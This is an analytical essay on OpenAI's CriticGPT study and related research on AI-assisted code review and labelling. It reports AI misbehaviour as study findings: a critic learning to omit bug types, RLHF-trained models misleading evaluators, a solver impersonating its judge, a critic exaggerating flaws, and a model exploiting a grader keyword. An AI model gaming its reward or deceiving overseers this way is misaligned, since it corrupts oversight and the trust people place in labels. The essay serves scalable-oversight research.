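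Experiments with other reviewers suggest that a low human catch rate is normal. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a five-file change to a Java program. Without telling the participants, the researchers had planted two bugs: a condition that left out a customer level included in the documentation, and a missing `break` statement. Fifty-two people found the faulty condition, 50 found the missing `break`, and 30 found neither. Participants were more likely to find the faulty condition when its file came first (34 of 56) than when it came last (18 of 50).

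Instructions can matter even more. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), an experiment with 150 participants, found that asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist did not significantly improve detection further. A human baseline therefore depends partly on the instructions, and a one-sentence instruction can change it substantially.

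McAleese and colleagues also don't report how many contractors were in OpenAI's human baseline, though they do report the contractors' experience and where they came from. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, calls for the number of people in a human baseline, their qualifications and how they were recruited. If there were only a dozen contractors, two or three hurried reviewers could noticeably lower the human result.

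McAleese and colleagues say it is "surely possible" to find people who would outperform the models, and that the contractors in this comparison represent the experienced workers who label data for ChatGPT. That is the right group for OpenAI to test, because a critic would be helping these workers. A software company can't infer from this result whether CriticGPT would beat its own senior engineers.

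### Catching more bugs by saying more

Throughout the project, the researchers found that a critique was more likely to catch a bug when it made more claims. Models that hallucinated bugs more often also caught more real ones. Part of this is simple probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each comment has a 20 percent chance of describing the known bug and a 15 percent chance of being false, independently of the others:

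| Comments in the critique | Chance of catching the known bug | Chance of at least one false claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 28% |
| 4 | 59% | 48% |
| 8 | 83% | 73% |

The eight-comment critic is no better at reading code than the two-comment one, but a test that counted only caught bugs would rank it far higher. To show that one critic is better, an experimenter has to compare both caught bugs and false alarms.

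For detected bugs, McAleese and colleagues plotted how often critiques were comprehensive against how often they made spurious claims. Without its search procedure, CriticGPT was much more precise than ChatGPT but could be less comprehensive, which the researchers attributed to its caution and its smaller share of compute. Across the search's four length settings, those that produced more comprehensive critiques also produced more false claims.

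The clearest evidence that the critique data helped comes from comparing CriticGPT with a weaker version of ChatGPT. The production ChatGPT had received much more training than any of the research models, so the team trained another version on a subset of its data, with a training length and settings closer to CriticGPT's. Even without the search, CriticGPT had higher precision and recall than this version on detected bugs. Writing more comments can't explain both gains, because extra comments would tend to raise recall and lower precision.

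OpenAI attributes the 63 percent preference for CriticGPT over the production ChatGPT on natural bugs partly to fewer nitpicks and hallucinated bugs. Both models still produced far more of these than people did, and McAleese and colleagues describe CriticGPT's absolute rate as "still quite high".

The figures for false claims are also less reliable than those for caught bugs. Only the known bug comes with a description to check against. To judge any other claim, a rater has to know the subject, and the raters came from the same pool as the human critics, who sometimes didn't know the libraries. A rater might accept a confident false claim about an unfamiliar library, which would make a model look more precise than it is. A rater could also reject a correct but obscure complaint, which would make the model look less precise.

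### Errors the critic learned to leave out

For most of the project, the researchers' main measure was whether a critique included the known inserted bug. To check whether success on that measure carried over to natural errors, they plotted it against comprehensiveness on detected bugs. The search procedure generally improved both. But relative to ChatGPT, CriticGPT without search did better on inserted bugs than on detected ones, and the researchers report that during training it had learned to omit many types of error that were rarer among the inserted bugs.

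The reward could cause this. If contractors seldom insert a certain type of error, a comment about that type will seldom match the known bug or help a critique rank highly. Training then makes such comments less likely, even when they are true. McAleese and colleagues don't list the types that disappeared, so contractors using the critic in labeling can't tell from the paper which errors they still need to look for themselves.

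More recent work also suggests that results on planted bugs can be misleading, though some of it exaggerates the problem. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) tested five models on 100 short code changes with planted bugs and 50 real bug fixes from open-source projects. They scored the models with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.847 on the planted bugs and 0.066 on the real ones.

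A good part of that collapse probably comes from how the test was built. The real changes had a median length of 117 lines, against 5 for the injected ones. A program also located the real bugs by treating every passage that a fix removed or changed as a bug. Fixes often include tidying up, so a model would have lost marks for not flagging harmless code. On a separate benchmark of 50 real changes, where people had selected the comments a good reviewer should make, the same model scored 0.364. One of the three authors works at VibeOps, which sells a code-review tool.

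*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), however, offers evidence that inserted bugs can look natural. Experts examined 100 programs with bugs injected by a model and 100 from another collection, DebugBench, and judged which bugs had occurred naturally. The study found no evidence that they could reliably tell. But the paper describes DebugBench as a synthetic benchmark, so it is a doubtful source of natural bugs. Two bugs can also look equally natural even though one is much easier to find. For CriticGPT, the problem was also less how any single inserted bug looked than which types of bug contractors tended to insert.

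### Short programs that always contain a bug

The test programs were typically short, and each was a single block of code. McAleese and colleagues didn't test programs spread over several files or investigate bugs that involve many separate lines. Suppose one function returns a delay in seconds and another, much further down, treats it as milliseconds. Each function is correct on its own, so a critic has to connect the two to describe the problem. CriticGPT's comments each address a single quotation, which suits errors visible in one place, like the faulty `startswith` check. OpenAI listed long tasks and dispersed errors among the problems still to solve.

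Every program in both sets also had a known bug. A critic that always finds fault loses little on such a test, and the results don't measure how often CriticGPT would raise false alarms about correct code. On the hardware benchmark, GPT-4.1 missed 1.8 percent of the faulty designs and Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 3.5 percent, so a test with only faulty designs would rank GPT-4.1 higher. But Mahmud also gave the models a correct version of every design, and GPT-4.1 rejected 58.8 percent of those, while Haiku rejected 1.8 percent.

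## Whether human–critic teams missed or invented errors

A critic's false alarms do less harm if the person using it recognizes and deletes them. McAleese and colleagues tested whether contractors could do this by having some of them start from CriticGPT's critique. They compared the resulting critiques with those written by unaided contractors and by CriticGPT alone. The human–critic teams invented fewer problems than CriticGPT, but more than unaided contractors. They also missed fewer problems than unaided contractors, but no fewer than CriticGPT.

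### Starting from the critic's draft

Contractors working alone started with an empty form, while those working with CriticGPT started with one that already contained its comments, each under the passage it concerned. They could keep, delete or reword these comments and add their own. The final comments were the team's critique, which other contractors rated blind, as in the tests of CriticGPT alone.

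The researchers counted the average number of actions contractors took per critique. Contractors often left comments unchanged or deleted them. They edited or added comments less often.

Keeping a comment took no action, so these counts don't distinguish contractors who checked a comment from those who never read it. Deletions are better evidence that contractors were paying attention, but McAleese and colleagues don't break the counts down by whether the comments were true, so we can't tell how many deletions were correct.

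### Missed errors

The teams' critiques were substantially more comprehensive than those of unaided contractors, for both inserted and detected bugs. OpenAI described this as the AI augmenting people's skills. But the teams' critiques were no more comprehensive than those CriticGPT wrote alone.

The teams' improvement over unaided contractors doesn't show that the person contributed anything, because a contractor who submitted CriticGPT's draft unchanged would have scored exactly as well as CriticGPT, and so would have beaten most colleagues who worked alone. Unaided contractors caught fewer bugs mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and the draft supplied the extra comments before anyone had read the code. A useful control would have been to ask unaided contractors for four comments each, the number CriticGPT averaged.

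More surprisingly, the teams did no better than CriticGPT. Two reviewers who overlook different things should miss less together than either does alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that CriticGPT catches 70 percent of severe problems and a contractor independently catches 40 percent. Both would miss only 0.3 × 0.6 = 18 percent of the problems, so the team would catch 82 percent. The actual teams may have shown no such gain because the contractors could find little that CriticGPT had missed, or because they stopped looking once they had a plausible list. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because nobody recorded what the same contractor would have found in the same program without CriticGPT's draft.

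OpenAI's unaided contractors seldom invented errors but missed many, and *WhoSaidIt* (2026) found the same pattern in a different task, labeling texts by attributes of the speaker, such as being male, female or vegetarian. Annotators saw the model's answer only after giving their own, to avoid anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The study also compared labels from an earlier, routine round of annotation with a corrected set. For eight of the nine attributes, the routine labels had a precision above 0.9, but their recall was often around 0.5. The model had caught some of the omissions, including one on an Italian speaker's remark that something "doesn't look vegetarian". The comparison concentrated on examples where people and the model disagreed, so it overstates how much annotators miss on ordinary texts.

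### Invented errors

The contractors did improve on CriticGPT's draft in one respect: their critiques contained hallucinated bugs and nitpicks less often.

| What raters looked for | Unaided contractors | Human–critic teams | CriticGPT alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missed severe problem | Most often | Less often | About as often as the teams |
| A hallucinated bug or nitpick | Least often | In between | Most often |

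OpenAI could also have reduced spurious claims without people by setting CriticGPT's search procedure to prefer shorter critiques, but CriticGPT would then have missed more bugs. McAleese and colleagues therefore compared the teams with CriticGPT at all four of its length settings, on detected bugs. The teams made fewer spurious claims than CriticGPT could at a similar level of comprehensiveness.

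The teams reported fewer hallucinated bugs with little or no loss in comprehensiveness, which is good evidence that the contractors could recognize some of the false comments. If they had deleted comments at random, they would have been as likely to remove a comment describing a known bug as a false one, and the critiques would have lost real bugs along with hallucinated ones.

Contractors may have removed a smaller share of CriticGPT's false claims than the ratings suggest. Raters had a description to check against only for the known bug, so if a contractor missed a false comment about anything else, a rater with similar knowledge had a good chance of missing it too. When CriticGPT worked alone, raters also saw the obvious false comments that a contractor would have deleted.

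The teams also reported more false problems than unaided contractors did. Some contractors evidently kept claims that they would not have made themselves.

### What "outperform" means

OpenAI opened its announcement with the finding that people who get help from CriticGPT to review ChatGPT's code "outperform those without help 60% of the time". Further down, OpenAI explained that a second, randomly chosen trainer preferred the human–CriticGPT team's critique to an unaided person's more than 60 percent of the time. The figure does not measure how often reviewers reached the right verdict.

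The paper reports that raters preferred the teams' critiques to unaided ones in 60.4 percent of comparisons, with a 69 percent interval of 58.0 to 62.8. If the comparisons were independent, a 95 percent interval would run from about 56 to 65, so raters did prefer the teams' critiques, though not overwhelmingly.

The overall preference also combines missed errors with invented ones. OpenAI's instructions listed the qualities raters should favor but didn't specify how much each should count. One rater might choose a team's critique because it caught a serious bug, while another might reject it because it also raised a false alarm. The win rate doesn't show how often either happened. It also concerns only the quality of critiques. In a separate test on competition problems, critiques did not significantly help contractors choose the correct program.

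The programs in this comparison contained detected bugs, which an earlier contractor had found without a critic. A critic should help more with bugs that people tend to miss, so the 60.4 percent win rate could understate what it adds on such bugs. The paper does not report a matching win rate for teams on inserted bugs.

CriticGPT alone beat unaided contractors by slightly more than the teams did:

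| Compared with unaided contractors, on detected bugs | Win rate | 69% interval | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT alone | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% | 91 |
| Human–critic teams | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% | 73 |

The intervals overlap. If the two results are independent, the 2.4-point difference has a standard error of about 3.3, so it could easily be due to chance. McAleese and colleagues don't report how often teams beat CriticGPT head to head. The Elo leads imply that CriticGPT would win about 52.5 percent of the time, but anything from about 46 to 59 percent would fit the data.

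Raters following OpenAI's instructions should have preferred the teams' critiques, which were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and contained fewer false claims, so an even result would be puzzling. The figures are consistent with raters slightly preferring the teams' critiques, up to about 54 percent of the time. Raters may also have cared less about false claims than the instructions asked, or failed to notice them.

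### Deciding which comment to delete

The critique of an encryption program that McAleese and colleagues printed, without identifying the hallucinated bug in it, shows how hard a contractor's part can be. The task was to write one Python function that encrypts a string with a given key and another that decrypts it. It comes from Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, and one of their participants wrote the answer. Slightly shortened and with clearer names, it was this:

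```python
from Crypto.Cipher import AES

def encrypt(message, key):
    cipher = AES.new(key, AES.MODE_EAX)
    ciphertext, _ = cipher.encrypt_and_digest(message)
    return ciphertext, cipher.nonce

def decrypt(ciphertext, nonce, key):
    cipher = AES.new(key, AES.MODE_EAX, nonce=nonce)
    return cipher.decrypt(ciphertext)
```

AES is a standard cipher. In EAX mode, it produces the encrypted message and a tag, a short code that lets the recipient check whether anyone has altered the message. The code in `encrypt` discards the tag by assigning it to an underscore.

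CriticGPT's critique contained two specific complaints. The first was that "Cryptodome" is the preferred name for the pycryptodome library, and that importing it as "Crypto" risks a clash with pycrypto, an outdated and insecure library. The second was that ignoring the tag is dangerous because the program then never checks whether the message is authentic.

A contractor would naturally start by encrypting a short message and decrypting it again. Given `b"hello"` (the `b` marks raw bytes in Python), the program returns `b"hello"`. The import works, and so does decryption without the tag. Both complaints look false from this test, and a contractor in a hurry might delete them.

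The complaint about the tag is correct. According to PyCryptodome's *Modern modes of operation for symmetric block ciphers*, modes such as EAX require the sender to deliver the tag with the encrypted message. If the tag doesn't match, the recipient shouldn't trust any of the message. Without that check, someone who intercepts a message and guesses that it begins "pay 100" can make it decrypt to "pay 900" by flipping one bit, even without knowing the key. A contractor could demonstrate this in a few lines of code, but would first have to think of tampering with the message.

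Perry and colleagues gave only a "partially secure" grade to answers that didn't authenticate the message. One participant, whose AI assistant had supplied code with this flaw, took the missing authentication tag to mean that no tag was needed. The study's percentages imply that only about 6 of the 14 people who worked without an assistant, and 7 of the 33 who had one, wrote an answer that was both correct and secure. Most participants were students, so OpenAI's contractors may have done better, but experience with Python doesn't necessarily include cryptography.

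The hallucinated bug must then be in the complaint about the import, though that complaint is partly true. According to PyCryptodome's *Installation* page, the name "Cryptodome" belongs to a separate package, pycryptodomex. A user who had only pycryptodome and changed the import as suggested would get an error on the first line. But the clash with pycrypto is real. Both libraries install under the same name, so the page warns against having both installed and recommends using the shared name only for applications that run in their own isolated environment.

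The best response to that comment is to remove the claim about the preferred name and keep the warning about the clash. This takes more knowledge and work than deleting the comment or leaving it unchanged, which may be why contractors edited comments less often.

CriticGPT also missed that `encrypt("hello", key)` raises an error in Python 3. The task asked for a function that encrypts a string, but the library accepts only bytes. A contractor would find the error immediately by running the function on ordinary text and could add a comment about it, but might never run the function if they only worked through CriticGPT's list.

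Some comments are much easier to check. On another participant's answer to the same task, CriticGPT commented that the decryption function returns bytes instead of text. Encrypting and decrypting "hello" confirms this, because the program prints `b'hello'`. Contractors could probably filter comments like this one well and would probably do worse on those that depend on a library's documentation or on how an attacker would behave.

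Maja Trębacz, who ran the team experiments, said in a later talk about a newer OpenAI code reviewer that even very experienced engineers had found it hard to judge comments on code they hadn't written. She had several times dismissed a comment on her own code and realized it was right only after studying it closely for an hour. Contractors who review ChatGPT's code didn't write it and have many more programs to get through, so some of the comments they deleted will have been correct.

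### A filter or an anchor

These results support two different views of the person's role. On the optimistic view, CriticGPT lists more problems than a contractor would find alone, and the contractor removes the false ones. The frequent deletions fit this view, and so does the teams' advantage over CriticGPT's trade-off curve, which random deletion can't explain.

On the other view, contractors anchor on CriticGPT's draft, adjusting it a little and adding almost nothing. That would explain why they rarely added new comments and why the teams caught no more errors than CriticGPT alone. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found similar anchoring in crowdworkers who saw a language model's suggestions for a deliberately ambiguous labeling task. The effect may have been weaker for OpenAI's contractors because they could run the code, whereas the crowdworkers had no correct answer to test a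 suggestion against.

Recognizing a false comment and finding an unmentioned bug are different tasks, so contractors can be good at one without being good at the other. The results are fairly good evidence that contractors filtered out some false claims, but they contain no sign that contractors made up for the bugs CriticGPT missed. The second finding is more worrying for oversight. CriticGPT learned to consistently overlook some types of bug that were rare in its training data, and a contractor who starts from its draft may overlook them too.

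Trainers also did not filter out every hallucination. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that models still hallucinate and that "sometimes trainers make labeling mistakes after seeing those hallucinations." This is firmer than the paper's abstract, which mentions only the risk that hallucinated bugs could mislead people. OpenAI did not report how often this happens, so nobody outside the company can compare how many labels CriticGPT made worse with how many it improved. The hallucinations also may not have caused the mistakes, since a trainer might have mislabeled the same answer anyway.

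The pattern of these mistakes matters as well as their number. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a study of people reviewing AI suggestions, cites earlier research in which errors were more systematic when annotators corrected a machine's draft and more random when they worked from scratch. Systematic errors are worse for RLHF because they don't cancel out in the reward model as random ones partly do. McAleese and colleagues note that critics could remove some human biases while introducing new, consistent ones. The usual check, measuring how often two contractors agree on the same answer, could miss such errors because contractors who start from the same draft may both accept the same mistake.

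## Whether better critiques produce better labels

A critic improves ChatGPT only if contractors who use it find more bugs, finding more bugs makes their labels more accurate, and more accurate labels produce a better model. McAleese and colleagues tested the first condition well and the second a little, but they did not test the third.

"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" describes an ideal evaluation that would train one policy with labels from contractors who had a critic and another with labels from contractors who didn't, then compare the code the two policies write. The researchers considered this too expensive and assumed instead that catching more bugs leads to a better policy. One reason they gave for doubting this assumption is that a critic can add consistent biases to the labels.

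Better critiques may not produce better labels, because a critique only lists problems and the contractor still has to reach a verdict. Suppose a contractor has to choose between the faulty "/safedir" function and the longer one that compares whole directory names. The critic correctly reports the similar-name vulnerability in the first and invents a problem in the second. The contractor now knows about a real bug they would have missed, but because both answers look flawed, they may be no more likely than before to pick the sound one.

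### The audit of "flawless" answers

ChatGPT's training data included many answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT, without its search procedure, on a large subset of these. Whenever the critique named a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again using the critique. In 24 percent of those reviews, the contractor reported that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate replication, a second contractor without critiques gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6 percent of the time.

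The 24 percent covers only the answers that CriticGPT flagged, while the paper describes no such restriction on the 6 percent, so the two figures don't show that the critiques quadrupled the number of bad labels caught. Comparing them requires the share of answers that CriticGPT flagged, which the paper doesn't give. If CriticGPT flagged a quarter of the answers, the audit downgraded 0.25 × 24 = 6 percent of all the answers it covered, the same percentage as second contractors did unaided. If CriticGPT flagged half, the audit downgraded 12 percent.

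A fairer test would have given the same flagged answers to second contractors without showing them the critiques. If they had also downgraded 24 percent, CriticGPT would have helped by choosing which answers to recheck, but its comments would have added nothing. The selection would still be useful because, with a quarter of the answers flagged, contractors would find as many bad labels as before while rereading a quarter as many answers. McAleese and colleagues also found that starting with the answers whose critiques the reward model scored highest raised the chance of catching a problem and lowered the rate of hallucinations.

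The audit also had no answer key. The "hundreds of errors" in the paper's abstract are problems that a contractor accepted after reading a critique, and contractors sometimes accept hallucinated problems. Most of the tasks weren't code, so contractors often couldn't check a critique by running something. The audit is still fairly strong evidence that CriticGPT's training carried over to tasks it had not practiced, because contractors probably wouldn't have accepted a quarter of its complaints if it had been flagging answers at random.

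### Choosing between two competition programs

McAleese and colleagues measured label accuracy directly in one experiment, described in the paper's appendix. They used programming-contest problems that came with test suites, so they knew which solutions were correct. For each hard problem, they sampled ChatGPT repeatedly until they had one solution that passed the tests and one that failed. A contractor then saw both solutions, with a critique of each, and had 20 minutes to decide which was correct without running any code.

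The critiques didn't significantly improve the labels. The paper's chart shows a small effect that could be due to chance. The researchers suspected that the bugs were too hard for the critic to spot, because they had used a lot of computing power to search for difficult pairs of solutions but sampled only one critique per solution. The critic was also an early one of GPT-4's size that didn't use Force Sampling Beam Search, so the result doesn't show that the finished CriticGPT would have failed.

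The test was also harder than ordinary labeling in one respect, because contractors, who can normally run code, could not do so. It was more realistic than the tests on known bugs in that half of the solutions were correct, so a critic that found fault with everything would have been useless.

Newer models have done better on similar problems, though with language models in place of the contractors. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model write and defend an answer, and a weaker model judge whether it was correct. In one condition, a critic also said whether it agreed and why. The critic made the judge more accurate in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the judge approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many correct ones as it did without the critic. The critic had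 no measurable effect in the other two, which were among the three pairings tested on contest programming.

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. Neither condition held in the two pairings that didn't benefit. The judges in those pairings checked answers themselves much less often after receiving a critique, which would count as over-reliance in a contractor. With only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of these conditions from that of the models' general ability. They later added mathematics problems and stated the result more simply in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, writing that the judge has to be above some threshold of ability.

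### How often answers are faulty

Whether a critic improves labels depends on how many of the answers contain bugs. Suppose contractors label 1,000 programs as sound or buggy. Working alone, they detect 40 percent of the buggy programs and wrongly label 5 percent of the sound ones as buggy. With a critic, they detect 70 percent but wrongly label 20 percent. These rates are hypothetical, but they follow the pattern in OpenAI's results, where people working with a critic missed fewer bugs but reported more nonexistent ones than people working alone.

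| | 10% buggy, alone | 10% buggy, with critic | 50% buggy, alone | 50% buggy, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buggy programs approved | 60 | 30 | 300 | 150 |
| Sound programs marked down | 45 | 180 | 25 | 100 |
| **Wrong labels** | **105** | **210** | **325** | **250** |

The same critic doubles the number of wrong labels when one program in ten is buggy and cuts it by almost a quarter when half are. At these rates, it reduces errors only when more than a third of the programs are buggy. OpenAI's main tests were therefore the best possible case for a critic, because every program had a known bug. Contractors doing routine labeling would be closer to the left half of the table.

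Counting wrong labels can be too pessimistic, however, because RLHF often relies on comparisons. If a contractor compares a buggy program with a sound one, prefers whichever they haven't marked down, and picks at random when they have marked down both or neither, then at the same rates they choose the sound program 67.5 percent of the time alone and 75 percent of the time with the critic. This improvement depends only on the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, which rises from 0.35 to 0.50, and not on how common bugs are. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty automatic graders, identifies the same difference, called Youden's index, as the factor by which random grading errors weaken the training signal.

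When both programs in a pair are sound, a false alarm about only one of them leads the contractor to record a baseless preference for the other. This happens in 9.5 percent of such pairs when the contractor works alone and 32 percent when the contractor uses the critic. These preferences do the most harm when the critic repeatedly flags the same harmless habit, such as opening a file only for reading, because the reward model then learns to penalize that habit.

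### What wrong labels do to a model

The best-known evidence that bad judgments produce a misleading model comes from a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues. Students approved more of a model's programs after RLHF, although hardly more of them were correct. On problems the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of programs the students wrongly approved rose from 29.6 to 47.9 percent. In a second experiment, evaluators had three minutes to judge answers to questions about long stories, and wrong approvals rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent when the model was trained with a reward model made for the task. As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with the true answers as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and they misled people far less often when they were wrong. This supports the third claim, at least for the large step from weak labels to perfect ones.

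Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) criticized the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They inspected the code and found that the reward models never saw the stories, and that the model being trained saw stories cut so short that about 87 percent of the questions were unanswerable. That model had little chance to learn to answer correctly, so it could gain reward only by sounding correct. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information by design, because real evaluators don't have time to read everything either.

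Chandna and colleagues restored the stories in one of the two story settings, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but it didn't game the reward either, so the missing text can't fully explain the original result. They did not repeat the part with human evaluators.

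They also didn't retrain the programming model, the case closest to CriticGPT. They found problems in that setup too, where about a third of the prompts were cut off and programs were limited to 384 tokens. A tight limit might itself push a model toward dense code that people struggle to read. The programming result is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed in 2024, though nobody has overturned it. *Machine Bullshit*, a 2025 paper on language models' disregard for truth, found a related effect with a different measure. After RLHF, models asserted claims much more often, especially claims they had rated as unlikely.

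Studies with automatic graders show more precisely which errors do harm. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a grader that was correct except for deliberate errors. Moderate random errors slowed learning but barely changed the models' final performance. A grader that always rejected correct answers in a certain format had the same effect, because the models stopped using that format.

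Consistently approving wrong answers was far more damaging. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, accuracy stalled at 64.3 percent when the grader accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", compared with 85.6 percent with a faultless grader. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6 percent. The model had started to write Python-like code followed by a made-up result. Few answers contained the word at the start of training, so the grader's initial error rate was low and did not predict the drop. The planted error did no such harm when it worked only half the time, because the model gained too little from it.

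This suggests that a critic's consistent false alarms are less dangerous than its consistent misses. If CriticGPT always flags a harmless habit, ChatGPT can drop the habit and lose little. But if CriticGPT has learned to leave out certain types of bug, and contractors who start from its draft miss them too, ChatGPT can write those bugs without penalty. Contractors working without CriticGPT miss more bugs overall, but different people may miss different ones. A critic could therefore reduce the number of wrong approvals and still make the remaining ones easier for a model to exploit. No one has measured whether this happens.

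The damage may also be less than the arithmetic experiments suggest. A model exploits a gap only if that is easier than getting the answer right. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, incomplete unit tests accepted wrong programs and inflated the reward during training by 8.37 points, but accuracy on new problems hardly changed. The reward model in RLHF can also average out much of the random error. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on preference data with a quarter of the labels randomly corrupted, and they scored 0.804 on a standard benchmark, close to models trained on the original labels. With every label random, the score was 0.532.

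Policies vary widely in how much random error they tolerate. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that Qwen models kept improving at mathematics and science with up to 70 percent of the rewards corrupted, but they got worse on graph problems with 50 percent corrupted, as did Llama models generally. So even if OpenAI had known how many labels a critic corrects, it couldn't have calculated from that how much better ChatGPT would become.

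### Training with and without a critic

By December 2026, nobody appears to have published the comparison that McAleese and colleagues described, in which human contractors label data for two otherwise identical models. Some experiments cover part of it, such as *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), in which people guided a language model in labeling preferences. The resulting labels agreed with a trusted set more often than labels from people or models alone, and reward models trained on carefully verified data improved on every benchmark. But the people did not read critiques, and a better reward model does not guarantee a better policy.

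*RLHS* (2025) compared assistants trained on feedback given immediately with assistants trained on feedback given after a simulation of what happened next. The second group did better, which fits the idea that better-informed judgments produce better models. But a critic is a less reliable source of information than the simulation, because some of what it reports is false.

The closest experiment comes from Google DeepMind. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on competition-style mathematics with a weaker language model as the judge. In one version the judge saw only the solution. In the other it also saw a critique. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the outcome, apart from one reference run:

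| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45 percent of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. More important in practice, accuracy with the critic held up as training went on. Without a critic, accuracy peaked and then fell, and a developer would have needed an answer key to know when to stop. It fell because the model learned to fool the judge. By 60 percent of the way through training, almost all of its solutions included text that impersonated the judge or the critic.

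This is good evidence that a critic can improve a model through the reward, but it doesn't transfer directly to CriticGPT. The critic and the solver were the same model in two roles, and the critic earned reward whenever the judge rejected a solution. Without a cap on its visible length, the critic got solutions rejected by writing at length, and accuracy collapsed, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in their own summary of the work. Even with a cap of 150 words or less, it sometimes used capital letters and claimed "catastrophic" flaws. CriticGPT's search gives a bonus for every additional comment, and CriticGPT's effect on contractors' verdicts, as opposed to their critiques, is unknown.

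A model can still improve when its critic is misleading. Kenton and colleagues describe a parallel experiment by Wells and others in which the critic learned to sway the judge with spurious objections, yet the solver's accuracy rose. If such objections mostly cause the judge to reject correct solutions, this result would fit the finding that wrong rejections do less harm than wrong approvals.

Kenton and colleagues also tried critics that stayed fixed while the solver trained. In preliminary runs, these did no better than having no critic, and the researchers concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the solver. OpenAI's critic was also fixed. Contractors would use it to label a batch of answers, and ChatGPT would then train on a reward model that reflected whatever the critic had missed. But CriticGPT was trained specifically as a critic, and people would check its comments, so it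 might have fared better than DeepMind's fixed critics. To keep up with new kinds of mistakes, OpenAI would still have to collect fresh labels and retrain the critic as ChatGPT changed.

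## Other experiments with AI-assisted human raters

When OpenAI's contractors opened the form, CriticGPT's comments were already in it. Other researchers have given raters optional critiques, suggested labels, several candidate answers, or only the evidence a model had found. Most of these experiments had an answer key, so researchers can tell when the help made raters more accurate and when it led them to repeat the model's mistakes. Most also used crowdworkers, who usually have less practice at the task than those contractors.

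### Optional critiques of summaries

CriticGPT's direct predecessor is a model that Saunders and colleagues trained at OpenAI in 2022 to criticize summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a longer text, such as a story's setting, and labelers listed as many of its flaws as they could. Some labelers also saw eight critiques from the model, minus any duplicates, starting with those the model scored as most helpful. They could click on a critique to copy it into their own list and edit it there.

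Some of the summaries came from a model and some from labelers doing their best. Others came from labelers who deliberately included a flaw that was hard to spot. These writers described the flaw and later judged whether other labelers had found it and whether their complaints were valid. On the misleading summaries, the critiques helped considerably:

| On misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
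|---|---|---|
| Labelers who found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of complaints judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid complaints per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid complaints per summary (calculated from the two rows above) | about 0.23 | about 0.39 |

The share of valid complaints hardly changed, but labelers with critiques made more complaints, so they also made more invalid ones. The same effect may partly explain why contractors working with CriticGPT invented more problems than contractors working alone.

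The critiques also lowered labelers' average rating of model-written summaries, from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Labelers found fault with 78 percent of the summaries with critiques and 54 percent without them. Nobody knew the right score for these summaries, so the lower ratings may have been more accurate or merely harsher. The largest increase was in minor flaws, although labelers also found more serious ones. Saunders and colleagues had first tried having people compare answers, which is closer to the judgment RLHF needs, but found this harder to work with.

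In another early experiment, reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people answer difficult multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable language model. The participants did better than both the model alone and people without it.

### Suggestions that shift the label

Unlike a critique, a suggested label gives the rater an answer. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, 410 annotators labeled quotations from community conversations, mostly about health and vaccine decisions during the COVID-19 pandemic in New York. Five people labeled each quotation, choosing from 20 labels such as "not wanting to get the virus".

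Without suggestions, a majority of the five annotators chose 40 percent of the labels that GPT-4 had picked. When annotators saw GPT-4's picks, that figure rose to between 81 and 87 percent, depending on how the picks appeared. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent the shift. One label, for people who based their decision on data, rose from 4 of the 200 quotations to 19.

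The experiment also compared suggestions written beneath the quotation with labels already highlighted in the form. The format made little difference to majority votes but more to unanimous ones. The five annotators unanimously chose 8 percent of GPT-4's labels when they saw no suggestions and 38 percent when the form highlighted the labels in advance, the highest figure for any format. Annotators who saw suggestions worked no faster but felt more confident.

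Because the quotations had no single correct label, the experiment measured how much people's labels shifted, not whether they were wrong. GPT-4's F1 score was 0.47 against labels from unaided people and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. So if OpenAI checked a critic against labels that contractors had made with the critic's help, the critic would look better than it was.

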